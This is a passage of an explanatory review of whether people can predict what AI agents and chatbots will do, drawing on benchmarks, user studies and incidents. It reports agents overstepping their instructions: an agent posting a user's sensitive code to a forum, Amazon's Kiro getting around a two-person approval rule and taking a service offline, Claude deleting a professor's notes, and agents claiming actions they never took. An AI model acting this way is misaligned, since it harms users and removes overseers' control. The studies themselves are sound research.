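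Formal notation also protects people less than Dijkstra's argument suggests. The command `find . -delete -name "*old*"` is formal, and so were the logic formulas that even researchers often got wrong in Greenman and colleagues' study. A defender of Dijkstra could answer that these mistakes at least have a remedy, because a reader can look up the single meaning of a formula but not which backup a colleague means by "the old one".

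Language models have since made it practical to turn a request in English into a formal command. A person who knows the notation can read the command before it runs, which keeps some of the protection that Dijkstra valued. He was right that such machines would be difficult to make, since it took more than 40 years. Whether they are also difficult to use depends largely on how they translate the request, and a person who lets an agent run its own commands may never see the translation.

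### What an agent has to fill in

Suppose someone tells an agent, "Clear out the old backup, we're short of space." The agent lists the folder and finds three files:

```
backup-2025-11.zip
backup-2026-05.zip
backup-laptop.zip
```

A command can't contain the words "the old one" and leave the file system to work out the rest. Before the agent can run anything that changes a file, its language model has to settle at least three things:

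| What the request leaves open | Some possible readings |
|---|---|
| The operation | Delete it, compress it, or move it to another disk |
| The object | The file from November 2025, the one from the laptop, or both |
| The scope | Only the file in this folder, its online copy too, or every copy on every machine |

These readings combine into 27 possible actions, though the person probably had only one in mind. Even if the model interpreted each line correctly 80% of the time, and the interpretations were independent, it would get all three right only about half the time (0.8³ = 0.512).

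The model usually has clues. If the folder contains a note that someone has retired the laptop, the user more likely wants `backup-laptop.zip` deleted. But the person who wrote the request may not know that the note exists, or that the agent will read it. To predict the action, they would have to know what the agent will find and how it will weigh it. With `rm *old*`, they only had to know the pattern rule and the file names.

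### How often agents guess wrong

Ji and colleagues tested what agents do with such requests in UnderSpecBench, a set of 69 kinds of task published in July 2026. The tasks involve building and running software, such as deleting an unused branch of a project's code or restarting a test server. Each is based on a documented incident, a known security flaw or a tool's documented behavior.

The researchers wrote 32 versions of the request for each task, 2,208 in all. They varied how clearly the request stated the action (four levels), how precisely it identified the object (four levels), and whether the action would affect something contained or a shared, live system (two levels). The files, the tools and the correct action stayed the same. The agents ran commands without asking for approval, and a program compared the state of the system before and after each run.

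The agent crossed at least one boundary in 27.0 to 46.3 percent of all runs, meaning that it changed the wrong object or did more than the task required. The paper's abstract puts this at 55.8 to 67.8 percent of runs, but that range applies only to runs in which the agent acted.

| Agent software and language model | Runs in which it acted | Runs in which it overstepped | Oversteps as a share of runs in which it acted |
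|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 27.9% | 58% |
| OpenCode with Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 32.2% | 56% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 46.3% | 56% |
| Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 27.0% | 56% |
| Codex with Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 32.6% | 68% |

Four of the five agents overstepped at nearly the same rate once they acted, but they differed in how readily they acted. DeepSeek-v4 had both the most correct runs and the most oversteps because it almost always acted.

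Vagueness about the object lowered the agents' performance the most. When the request named the object exactly, 67.9 percent of their actions were correct and went no further than necessary. At the vaguest level, with phrases like "the old one", only 8.6 percent were. No model could reliably pick the right file if several fitted the description and nothing else distinguished them. It could still have stopped, but the agents acted in 59.5 percent of runs at the vaguest level.

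The agents acted almost as often when the action affected a shared or live system (64.0 percent of runs) as when it was contained (65.5 percent). A person asked to restart something would probably check more carefully if customers were using it. Someone who left a dangerous request vague because they expected the same care from an agent would have been wrong about all five agents.

The overall rates aren't estimates of how often ordinary requests go wrong, because all 32 versions of each request counted equally and only two of them fully stated both the action and the object. Two of the three models were also small, and stronger models have appeared since.

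### Rules that the user never mentioned

An agent can finish a task and still do something its user would have forbidden, so *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores the two separately. It uses seven versions of each of 48 tasks, such as setting permissions on a folder or writing a report from access logs. One version is complete, and the others leave the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. For example, one task asks for an exact count of the lines in a file. One altered version asks instead for "a suitable summary", and another names the file without saying what to produce.

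The researchers ran every version three times with each combination of five language models and four kinds of agent software, for a total of 20,160 runs.

| Version of the request | Finished the task | Kept to the rules | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
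| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When constraints were ambiguous or missing, completion fell by an average of only 2.1 percentage points, but compliance fell by an average of 73.0. A user who forgets to state a rule gets finished work that looks much like work done properly, whereas one who forgets to state the goal will usually notice because the work comes back unfinished or with a question.

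The agents did less badly than the 73-point drop suggests. Huang and colleagues scored them against the same rules in every version, including rules that the request no longer mentioned. They also deliberately gave the agents tools that broke those rules, such as ones that opened protected files. A person in the same position might have used some of these tools too, but nobody tested this. Compliance fell by 52.1 points in the ambiguous version, which is a fairer test because it gave the agents some sign of a restriction.

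Still, agents nearly always followed a rule if they had been told it, and nearly always broke it if they hadn't. In these tasks, they held back because of what the instructions said, and hardly at all because they inferred what the user would want. A housemate asked to water the plants, by contrast, follows rules that are mostly unstated.

The low completion rates for unclear goals also need careful interpretation. When an agent asked a question, it received no answer, so the run counted as unfinished even if asking was sensible.

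### Going beyond what the user allowed

SmarterArticles' "one in five" figure for how often agents overstep comes from *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, October 2026), a benchmark that reports a rate of 19.2 percent. The researchers collected 44 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions and developed them into 286 tasks. They ran each task with 24 combinations of model, reasoning setting and agent software, for a total of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 to 26.6 percent across the combinations.

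For each task, the researchers wrote down the user's instruction, what would count as completing it, and one or more actions the user hadn't authorized. In one task, a user asks an agent to find out why some code won't compile and to consult an online forum. The agent may read the forum but not post there. In one run, it published some of the user's sensitive code in a forum reply and then gave the user the correct fix.

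That user would have received the answer they wanted. Among the runs that completed the task, 19.1 percent also included an unauthorized action, almost the same as the overall rate. Completing the task is therefore weak evidence that the agent stayed within its instructions.

Giving the models more time to reason barely changed how often they overstepped (19.3 percent at the low setting and 19.1 percent at the high one). In matched tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5 percent) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6 percent), so users who watch only for planted instructions would miss many cases. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped less often than those that didn't (14.0 percent compared with 21.6 percent), though other differences between the runs could explain some of this.

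Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one. This claim is too broad, because they built the tasks from cases in which agents had already overstepped, and each task gave the agent an opportunity to do so again. A request to convert a file may offer no such opportunity. The researchers could also have undercounted unauthorized actions in their own tasks, because they counted only those they had listed in advance.

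### An overstep is not always a surprise

In all three benchmarks, researchers defined acceptable behavior and checked whether the agent's actions matched it. This doesn't measure the interpretation gap, because nobody had to predict what the agent would do.

A user who knows that an agent tends to tidy up nearby files may correctly expect it to overstep that way again. Another user may expect an agent to act at once and be surprised when it stops to ask a question, even though a benchmark could count asking as good behavior.

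A low rate of overstepping doesn't make an agent easy to predict. Someone who predicted no overstepping in any run of Zhang and colleagues' benchmark would have been right 80.8 percent of the time but would have missed every overstep. An agent that always overstepped in the same way would be much easier to predict, though much less useful.

AM-Bench does show one limit on how well people can predict an agent's success, because it repeated each run. Given the six incomplete kinds of request, the DeepSeek-V4 Flash model succeeded at least once in three attempts in 39.9 percent of cases, but all three times in only 11.0 percent. The same request to the same agent therefore sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed in 28.9 percent of cases. Anyone who made one prediction for all three attempts would have been wrong at least once in each of those cases.

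People who have seen how a model handles complete requests may also misjudge how it will handle incomplete ones. Of the five models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates when the request was complete, but came fourth and fifth when it was incomplete.

### First-time users and "prompt gambling"

Studies of users give more direct evidence of people's expectations. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people use the agents Operator and Manus to plan a holiday, make slides or decide how to spend $2,000 on their own development. Most participants often used chatbots, but none had used an agent. The participants thought aloud as they worked, and the interviewer sometimes asked what they expected to happen next.

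Many participants didn't know what the agent would do in response to their first request. People hesitated over a request because they feared that the agent would do far more than they needed, which Shome and colleagues call "prompt gambling." One participant felt you had to "make sure that your initial prompt is perfect."

Some people responded to this uncertainty by writing very detailed requests to keep the agent from going astray. Others gave it only the first step, intending to check the result before continuing, but the agent treated that step as the whole task. Giving one step at a time would be sensible with a new colleague, who would expect more instructions.

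Some participants expected too little of the agent. One thought she had to supply source material for her slides, and was pleased when the agent did the research itself. Another asked for slides about bats and got photographs with hardly any text. He complained that the agent had assumed he was an expert, though he knew little about bats and couldn't give a talk from pictures alone. He hadn't mentioned how much he knew in his request, probably because it didn't occur to him that the agent lacked this information. Another participant said of this problem, "it doesn't think to ask, and you don't think to tell it."

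Participants also misread what the agents did. When Operator needed the user to sign in to a website, it asked them to "take over". One person thought it wanted him to make the slides himself and accused it of "throwing the job back at me". When Operator got stuck, it often gave no error message, and some people blamed their computer or their own ignorance.

Despite this, people generally liked the agents and completed most of the tasks, which the researchers had chosen to be easy. The study shows that newcomers were unsure what would happen and gives several examples of wrong expectations. It can't show how often they were wrong, because nobody scored their predictions. OpenAI has since merged Operator into another product, and some of the confusion may have come from Operator's particular buttons and messages.

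### Failures that people expect to miss

Experienced users have had more chances to learn what agents do. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for these users' complaints. They focused on cases where an agent carried out a task in a way its user didn't expect, which is close to the interpretation gap, and left out cases where the agent wasn't capable of the work.

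The researchers and a language model found 4,367 posts describing such failures and sorted them into 23 categories. The most common complaint, at 15.4 percent of the reported failures, was that an agent kept running without making progress. Agents ignored an explicit instruction in 13.0 percent of the failures, departed from an agreed plan in 11.5 percent, reported actions they had never taken in 10.3 percent, and worked outside the requested scope in 7.5 percent.

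These figures describe complaints, and people rarely post to say that an agent did what they expected, so the figures can't be used to estimate how often agents fail. But vague requests can't explain every surprise, since many of these users had stated a rule or approved a plan and the agent didn't follow it.

Mittal and colleagues then surveyed 73 people who regularly delegate work to agents. Each person read short scenarios about five of the 23 kinds of failure and rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. The failures people rated most serious were generally those they thought hardest to notice. The correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. People rated getting around a security control as among the most serious failures and among the hardest to notice. Flattery and needless questions are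 easy to spot because they appear in the agent's messages, but a disabled security check may not show up there.

In the survey, participants rated how easy failures were to notice, but they did not have to catch any as they happened. They may also have rated some failures as serious because they seemed hard to notice. Participants rated failures they had experienced as easier to notice than ones they found plausible but had not experienced, but they could only report experiencing a failure if they had noticed it. For example, only one of 14 people said that an agent had exposed their private information, but it may have happened to others without their knowledge.

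People also seem to forget many of the failures they notice. When Mittal and colleagues asked for an example at the start of the survey, only 36 of the 73 respondents described a specific failure. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, although 13 of the 16 people who later read about it said they had experienced it. How often people recalled a kind of failure unprompted was unrelated to how many recognized it from a scenario. If users predict an agent's behavior from the failures that come to mind, they are relying on an unrepresentative sample.

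### A law professor's lecture notes

In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, warned others about what had happened when he asked Anthropic's Claude to renumber some pages. Claude deleted a year of constitutional law notes and his current syllabus, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Baude returned from lunch to a message in which Claude admitted the mistake, according to the Russian radio station Говорит Москва's *Нейросеть Claude удалила годовые лекции профессора из Чикаго*.

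Baude's case differs from one in which someone asks an agent to delete "the old backup". His request may have left some things open, such as which documents to change or where the numbering should start, but no reasonable reading of "renumber the pages" includes deleting the notes. Describing the numbering more precisely might not have saved the notes. He could have added a rule against deleting anything, and agents in AM-Bench usually followed the rules they were given, but people have to foresee a danger, at least roughly, before they think to forbid it.

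Claude's message blamed its own "carelessness", but like the account that the PocketOS agent generated, it is weak evidence of the cause.

The page-number command in a word processor can misnumber the pages of a syllabus, but it can't erase the syllabus, so users can be confident about the worst it will do even if they don't fully understand it. An agent that guesses what the user meant spares them from learning the command. But while carrying out the request, it can do anything to the same files that its tools and permissions allow, so the user has much more to rule out.

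Whether people can anticipate what an agent will do depends partly on how it is set up. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 695 reported incidents involving AI systems with varying degrees of autonomy. They concluded that what a person can know, see, stop or undo when something goes wrong depends heavily on how much the system does between the points where a person is involved. In one incident, Amazon's agent Kiro was assigned to fix a bug. It had inherited an engineer's elevated access, got around a rule requiring two people to approve changes to live systems, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The same instruction would have had a much smaller range of possible effects if Kiro had started with fewer permissions.

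Baude was at lunch while Claude worked, so he couldn't see the deletion and stop it. But unlike the developer who lost 48,218 files, he restored everything from Dropbox.

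## How accurately people predict language models

The benchmarks of overstepping agents involved no prediction tasks, but other researchers have scored people's predictions about language models that only reply in text. These tasks test whether people can predict if a model will answer a question correctly, what it will answer, or how a written instruction will change its manner. Someone can be good at one of these and bad at another. For example, a person may rightly expect a model to get a train time wrong without knowing which wrong time it will give.

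### Whether a model will be right

Nobody can try a model on every question before relying on it, so people try a few and generalize. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls this process the human generalization function. It takes a model's answer to one question and gives a person's estimate of the chance that the model will answer another correctly.

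Researchers asked people online how likely a language model was to answer a particular question correctly, then showed them how a model had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgements, on questions from 79 tasks that ranged from law and literature to reasoning puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so the researchers increasingly picked pairs that seemed likely to change it. People revised their estimates more often after seeing a wrong answer than after seeing a right one.

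A more knowledgeable model can be less useful when people generalize from what they see it do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do all arithmetic and nothing else, and a second that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A person who sees the second model solve a hard calculus problem may conclude that it can do any mathematics, and then trust it with single-variable problems it can't solve.

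| | Questions the person gives it | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | Arithmetic only | 100 | 0 |
| Second model | Arithmetic and both kinds of calculus | 200 | 100 |

The second model can do everything the first can, but a third of its answers are wrong. Whether the person is worse off with it depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, the two models are equally useful, because 200 − 100 = 100. If it does more harm, the person is better off with the first model.

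Vafa and colleagues tested eight real models for this effect, using a small language model trained on the survey to estimate what people would expect of each. GPT-4 matched expectations best if people used a model whenever they thought it more likely to be right than wrong, but worst if they used it only when they were 99 percent sure it would be right. The scores at the 99 percent threshold ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they come from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so GPT-4's last place may be due to chance. Companies have since replaced all eight models several times, so the rankings are out of date.

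People in the survey also generalized wrongly about a real model, Llama-2. Its correct calculation of an economic quantity made them more confident that it could do a short piece of arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic wrong. It also correctly tracked players who swapped positions in one soccer match but failed on an almost identical puzzle.

The way people predict models may have changed less than the models themselves. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI's abilities to be correlated, and they still expected this after seeing evidence against it. The AM-Bench rankings for complete and incomplete requests showed that recent models' abilities are still uneven enough to mislead someone who expects this.

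People overrate language models' answers even after reading them. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) describes experiments in which participants read models' answers along with the models' usual explanations. On multiple-choice questions, participants generally overestimated how likely the answers were to be correct. A measure of each model's own confidence tracked its accuracy much better than participants' judgments did, so the explanations left out useful information.

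A user could also ask the model whether it will succeed. Barkan (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model tested was overconfident, though most could predict better than chance which tasks they would complete. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they worked, so an agent's optimistic report halfway through may be less reliable than its forecast at the start.

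### What a model will answer

A model's explanation of one answer might help people predict its answer to a similar question. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested this with 28 volunteers and GPT-4. Participants saw a yes-or-no question and a "robot's" answer, then predicted the robot's answer to a follow-up question. They did this first without the robot's explanation of its original answer and then with it.

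The explanations raised accuracy from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The results varied widely with the type of follow-up question.

| Follow-up question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a word of quantity, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| Added background facts | 76% | 82% |
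| Replaced a key term, such as "car" with "sports car" | 76% | 80% |
| Written by Llama-3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Reversed an assumption, such as "if there were no king but a president" | 36% | 40% |

People predicted the model's answer well when the follow-up question was nearly the same as the original, because they could assume the model would give the same answer. When the follow-up reversed an assumption, they did worse than a coin toss, and the explanation often didn't mention the condition that had changed.

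Each row covers 100 predictions, so the overall gain is about 15 more correct answers out of 700. That could be due to chance or to participants seeing the questions a second time. The rise in confidence is much larger. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and took this as a sign that the robot would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth use this case to show how a persuasive detail can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

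Hong and Roth found that explanations improved people's prediction accuracy by only two percentage points overall, and not at all on two of the seven kinds of question. Language models doing the same prediction task as judges gained more, about 15 points for the stronger judge and about 30 for the weaker one. The abstract's claim that explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy for both LLM judges and humans" therefore fits the judges' results but not the people's, and later in the paper Hong and Roth call the human gains "modest and uneven". The judges' gains are a poor guide to how people would do, because on the questions that people answered, the judge agreed with them only about 60 percent of the time.

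The standard in this study is fair because it compares each prediction with GPT-4's actual answer. The study's weaknesses are the small sample, the age of GPT-4 and the yes-or-no format, which leaves out nearly everything people normally ask a model to write.

Many requests have no correct answer, so predicting the reply means predicting a preference. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) had 300 people in the United States make nine choices about money, such as how many of 100 tokens to give to a stranger or stake on a bet. They then predicted the average choice of a chatbot acting for a busy user. Participants saw the chatbot's exact instructions and earned a bonus for each prediction within 10 percent of GPT-4o's average.

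In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people had chosen than to what GPT-4o chose. Participants also leaned towards their own choices. He and colleagues describe both errors with one formula:

prediction = ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + r × (AI's choice − average human choice)

Here ρ is how far people project their own preferences onto the AI, and r is how much of the difference between the AI and the average person they take into account. Suppose people give away 30 tokens on average, the AI gives 50, and a participant would give 10. If ρ is 0.4 and r is 0.25, the participant predicts (0.4 × 10) + (0.6 × 30) + (0.25 × 20) = 27 tokens. Only someone with a ρ of 0 and an r of 1 would correctly predict 50.

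In this model, as in the calculus example, a better AI can leave people worse off. Suppose a donor finds researching a charity too much trouble, and without research typically gives $10 more or less than they would with full information. An AI always gives $21 too much, but the donor notices only half of this error (r = 0.5). The AI therefore seems to be $10.50 off, which is worse than the donor's own $10, so the donor decides alone. If the company improves the AI so that it gives only $19 too much, it seems to be $9.50 off. The donor then hands over the decision and ends up $19 off instead of $10.

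Another 300 people predicted what other participants would choose, and they were substantially more accurate than the people predicting GPT-4o, so the problems weren't simply too hard to predict. Both groups leaned towards their own choices about as much. People who had used AI more were no more accurate about GPT-4o, and there was no sign that they projected their own preferences much less.

GPT-4o is an old model, and the researchers had it answer without reasoning first, so a newer model may choose more as people expect. But people's tendency to project, or expect a chatbot to choose as they would, is likely to persist, as He and colleagues point out. If a generous person and a stingy one both project onto the same chatbot, at least one of them will be wrong unless the chatbot adapts to each of them.

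Much of a capable language model's behavior seems regular enough to predict, which makes these errors harder to excuse. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), a statistical method used models' answers to questions about probability to predict their decisions in related cases. It accounted for 60 to 90 percent of the variation in those decisions for highly capable models, but much less for weaker ones. However, the method could learn from many of a model's earlier answers, which an ordinary user can't do, and the decisions were different from those in He and colleagues' study.

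### How an instruction will change a chatbot's manner

People who set up a chatbot usually write a system prompt, an instruction that applies to the whole conversation. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to write one for an emotional support chatbot. Before talking to it, they rated how strongly they expected it to show the traits in eight opposite pairs, such as empathetic and unempathetic, or honest and sycophantic (inclined to flatter).

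The researchers compared these ratings with a score taken from inside the language model, a small one called Llama-3.2-3B. To build the score for empathy, they had the model respond under instructions to be warm and under instructions to be cold, and recorded its activations, the numbers it calculates as it processes text. Subtracting the average for the cold responses from the average for the warm ones gave a list of numbers, **b**, that points in the direction of empathy. The score for a new system prompt is

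s = (**a** · **b**) / ‖**b**‖

where **a** is the list of activations at the end of the prompt and ‖**b**‖ is the length of **b**. If **b** were just (3, 4), its length would be 5. A prompt with activations (2, 1) would score (6 + 4) / 5 = 2, and one with (−2, 1) would score (−6 + 4) / 5 = −0.4, slightly towards coldness. Karny and colleagues then rescaled the scores so that 1 stood for the most extreme prompts they had generated.

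Participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyze. They expected more empathy, encouragement, truthfulness and honesty than the scores showed, and less sycophancy. Karny and colleagues call this an optimism bias. Participants were better at ranking prompts than at predicting how strong the effect would be. For all 15 traits, those who predicted more of a trait tended to get higher scores for it, with a correlation of 0.68 for empathy.

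The result of 11 out of 15 sounds worse than it is, because the 15 traits come from only eight ratings. Anyone who expected too much honesty was also likely to expect too little sycophancy, since these were opposite ends of one scale. Participants also couldn't know how extreme a prompt had to be to score 1, so some may have misjudged the scale instead of the chatbot.

The evidence for optimism is weaker still because some scores were much less reliable than others. The researchers checked the scores by generating prompts that called for different levels of each trait. The level requested accounted for 73 to 90 percent of the variation in the scores for empathy and four other traits, but only 56 or 57 percent for encouragement and sycophancy and 34 percent for hallucination, the opposite of truthfulness. Of the four desirable traits that people clearly overestimated, only empathy had one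 of the more reliable scores. People also slightly underestimated how respectful the chatbot would be, which doesn't fit a pattern of optimism.

The researchers calculated the score before the chatbot replied, so a participant could disagree with the score and still be right about the replies. The score does sometimes match the chatbot's behavior. One participant had explicitly asked for honesty, saw on the researchers' display that the chatbot scored low on it, and then received false information.

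### Judging a chatbot after talking to it

In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026), 246 people read a chatbot's system prompt, rated the chatbot on six traits, talked to it for ten minutes and rated it again. Half the prompts described a helpful assistant, and half described a bold character willing to play any role. The researchers were testing a display of the model's internal scores, but no participant saw it in the first session.

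The table gives the average error in that session, on a scale where each trait runs from −1 to 1. Someone who rated a trait at 0.2 when the score was −0.4 would be off by 0.6.

| | Before talking | After talking, against the original scores | After talking, against the average scores during the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful assistant | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Role-playing character | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

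These errors are large. If every trait's true score were 0.4 from the middle, choosing ratings at random would give an error of about 0.7, and answering zero for everything would give an error of 0.4. After the second session, the people who never saw the display thought they had become better at predicting the chatbot, by an average of 0.41 points on a seven-point scale, though this increase was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046).

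In the second set of ratings, people described a chatbot they had just talked to, so these ratings weren't predictions. They were further from the internal scores than the first set. Nobody tested whether the conversation had made people better at predicting the chatbot's next reply.

When participants disagreed with the scores, it isn't clear which were right. One participant asked for advice on making friends, found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic", and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy, though its empathy score had been negative on every turn. Karny and colleagues count this as the largest possible error on the trait, although they accept that the replies read as supportive. The participant had ignored the display, and wrote that they could "know whether it was honest, toxic, etc. on my own."

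Karny and colleagues prefer internal scores because a model's text may not reveal its internal state. For instance, a model might be strongly disposed to agree with a user without producing text that sounds flattering. Their scores were also more reliable than in the earlier study, and the level of a trait in a prompt explained at least 90 percent of the variation. But that check used prompts written to express a trait, so it doesn't show that the scores match how a reader would judge the replies in an ordinary conversation.

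In another conversation, the score did match the text. A participant who asked about retirement savings found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring", and its empathy score had fallen to about −0.5. Because the chatbot's replies are what matter here, ratings by people who read the conversations without taking part would be a fairer standard than the scores or the participants' own impressions.

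### What researchers expect from their own experiments

AI researchers know far more about language models than most people in these studies, and some write down what they expect before they run an experiment. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) registered 70 predictions, with numerical thresholds, about what would happen when language models were trained further. Fifty held, 17 failed at least in part, and three couldn't be settled. Experiments added later came with 17 new predictions, and 7 of those failed. In one case, the prediction was a gain of at least 5 and the result was a loss of 8.

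It is hard to tell whether 50 out of 70 is a good success rate, because the researchers chose what to predict and where to set the thresholds. A team can raise its rate by including predictions that are almost certain to be right. Still, the researchers had designed the training and knew exactly what went into it, and they were wrong fairly often about its results.

Results are similar when someone else chooses the questions. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that researchers, including those running the experiments, poorly predicted the main results of six AI experiments. This finding is based on only 22 sets of predictions.

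In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), a group of 25 experts predicted which of two research ideas, such as two ways of getting around a model's safeguards, would do better in tests. A system built on the language model GPT-4.1 beat them by a wide margin on ideas about language processing, but its developers couldn't rule out that it relied on superficial features of the descriptions. Choosing the better of two methods also differs from predicting what one model will do with one instruction, so the experts might have done better with a model they used every day.

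Experiments are hard to predict in other fields too. In *SciPredict* (2026), experts in the natural sciences correctly predicted only about 20 percent of experimental results, but they could tell which ones they were likely to get right.

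## Whether previews, questions and permission rules help

The user who complained about `find . -delete -name "*old*"` could have discovered the problem without learning that `find` works from left to right. Replacing `-delete` with `-print` would have listed everything in the folder without deleting it. The user knew which files should go, so seeing all the others in the list would have been a clear warning.

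A trial run like this lets people compare the action on the screen with the one they intended, instead of having to predict what a command will do. This works only if they read the list and nothing relevant changes before the real command runs. Agents can act differently from one run to the next, so an agent's preview is reliable only if the surrounding software then carries out exactly the actions displayed.

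### Restating the request in editable steps

Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023), in *What It Wants Me To Say*, describe an Excel add-in that restates users' requests. A user types a request, and a language model turns it into Python code that the user never sees. The add-in runs the code, displays the result, and translates the code back into short English steps, which the user can edit and run again.

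In their example, a journalist has a table of astronauts and types "calculate average mission length". The steps show that the software divided each astronaut's hours in space by the number of times "STS" appears in their list of missions. "STS" is a label for space shuttle flights, so this leaves out every other kind of mission. Joseph Acaba spent 3,307 hours in space on two missions, only one of them labelled "STS", so the software gives his average as 3,307 hours instead of 1,653.5. The wrong figure looks plausible, but someone who reads the steps can see the mistake and tell the software to count the commas in the list and add one.

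The add-in uses fixed rules to produce these steps from the code, so they are better evidence of what the software did than a language model's explanation of its own answer. Such explanations barely helped people predict what GPT-4 would do. The steps work less well as new instructions. When the researchers fed them back to the language model, the output matched the original about 85 percent of the time, so a user who approved the steps and reran them unchanged would get a different result about one time in seven.

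Liu and colleagues gave the add-in to 12 people and a version with general advice on wording requests to another 12. Everyone completed all three tasks. The people who saw the steps took an average of 33 minutes, compared with 28 for the other group, and needed more attempts, but neither difference was statistically significant.

The steps did help people understand what had gone wrong. One participant wanted to know how many Super Bowls New Orleans had won, but the software counted the games played there. The participant saw at once that it had used the "Host City" column and redirected it to "Winner". In another task, the software often checked only one or two of three conditions. People who had the steps were more likely to notice this and build on the partial answer, while the others tended to abandon it.

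Participants also said the steps made them trust the results more. The study can't show whether that trust was justified, because everyone eventually succeeded and the tables were short enough to check by eye.

Studies of database queries found clearer benefits. *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that lets people fix a query by editing its explanation, and reports better results than several existing methods. The system in *SQLucid* (2024) also displays intermediate results, and it helped 30 participants find data faster and more accurately. Unlike a command that deletes files, a query that only looks up data is safe to run before anyone has checked it, so the user can inspect real results.

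### Reading a plan before the agent starts

For a longer job, an agent can present a plan and wait for approval. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people supervise a simulated assistant, built on GPT-3.5, through six everyday tasks. Three of the six plans had flaws. About half the participants could edit the plans. The table covers the two groups who couldn't, and its last column shows how often the assistant succeeded when nobody intervened at any stage.

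| Task | Plan | Participants who trusted the plan | Success without intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 80–89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79–89% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90–97% | 44% |
| Set alarms | Sound | 94–97% | 95% |
| Book flights | Sound | 84–87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

People trusted the flawed plans about as often as the sound ones. Some of this trust was reasonable, because people were asked whether the plan could lead to a correct outcome, and the credit card plan usually did. The currency plan never did. It put the two requested transactions into one step, but the assistant could carry out only one action per step. People who could edit plans had a tutorial that covered this rule, but only 10 to 13 percent of them got a correct result.

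For the trip to Japan, the plan was correct, but the assistant then usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Nobody could have found this error by reading the plan. When people approved each action as it happened, the success rate rose, but only to between 22 and 23 percent.

On average, editing also made all three plans that were already sound slightly worse, and success at setting alarms fell from 89–95 percent to 75–82 percent. People who edited plans found the work more mentally demanding and frustrating. GPT-3.5 is far behind current models, and nobody's own money was at stake, so these success rates are weak evidence of how well today's agents perform. But a better model's remaining mistakes won't necessarily be easier to spot in a plan.

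### When agents ask and when they guess

Answering a clarifying question takes less effort than checking a whole plan, but the agent has to ask it. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed information from long tasks that agents could usually complete. They tested agents on each task with and without letting them question a simulated user, a language model that knew the missing details. The table shows results for three of the models on two sets of 100 altered tasks. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

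| Kind of task and model | Attempts in which it asked | Solved when it couldn't ask | Solved when it could ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using software tools: GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% |
| Using software tools: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% | 71% |
| Using software tools: Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% | 65% |
| Repairing code: GPT-5.2 | 81% | 69% | 91% |
| Repairing code: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 79% | 79% |
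| Repairing code: Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 73% | 72% |

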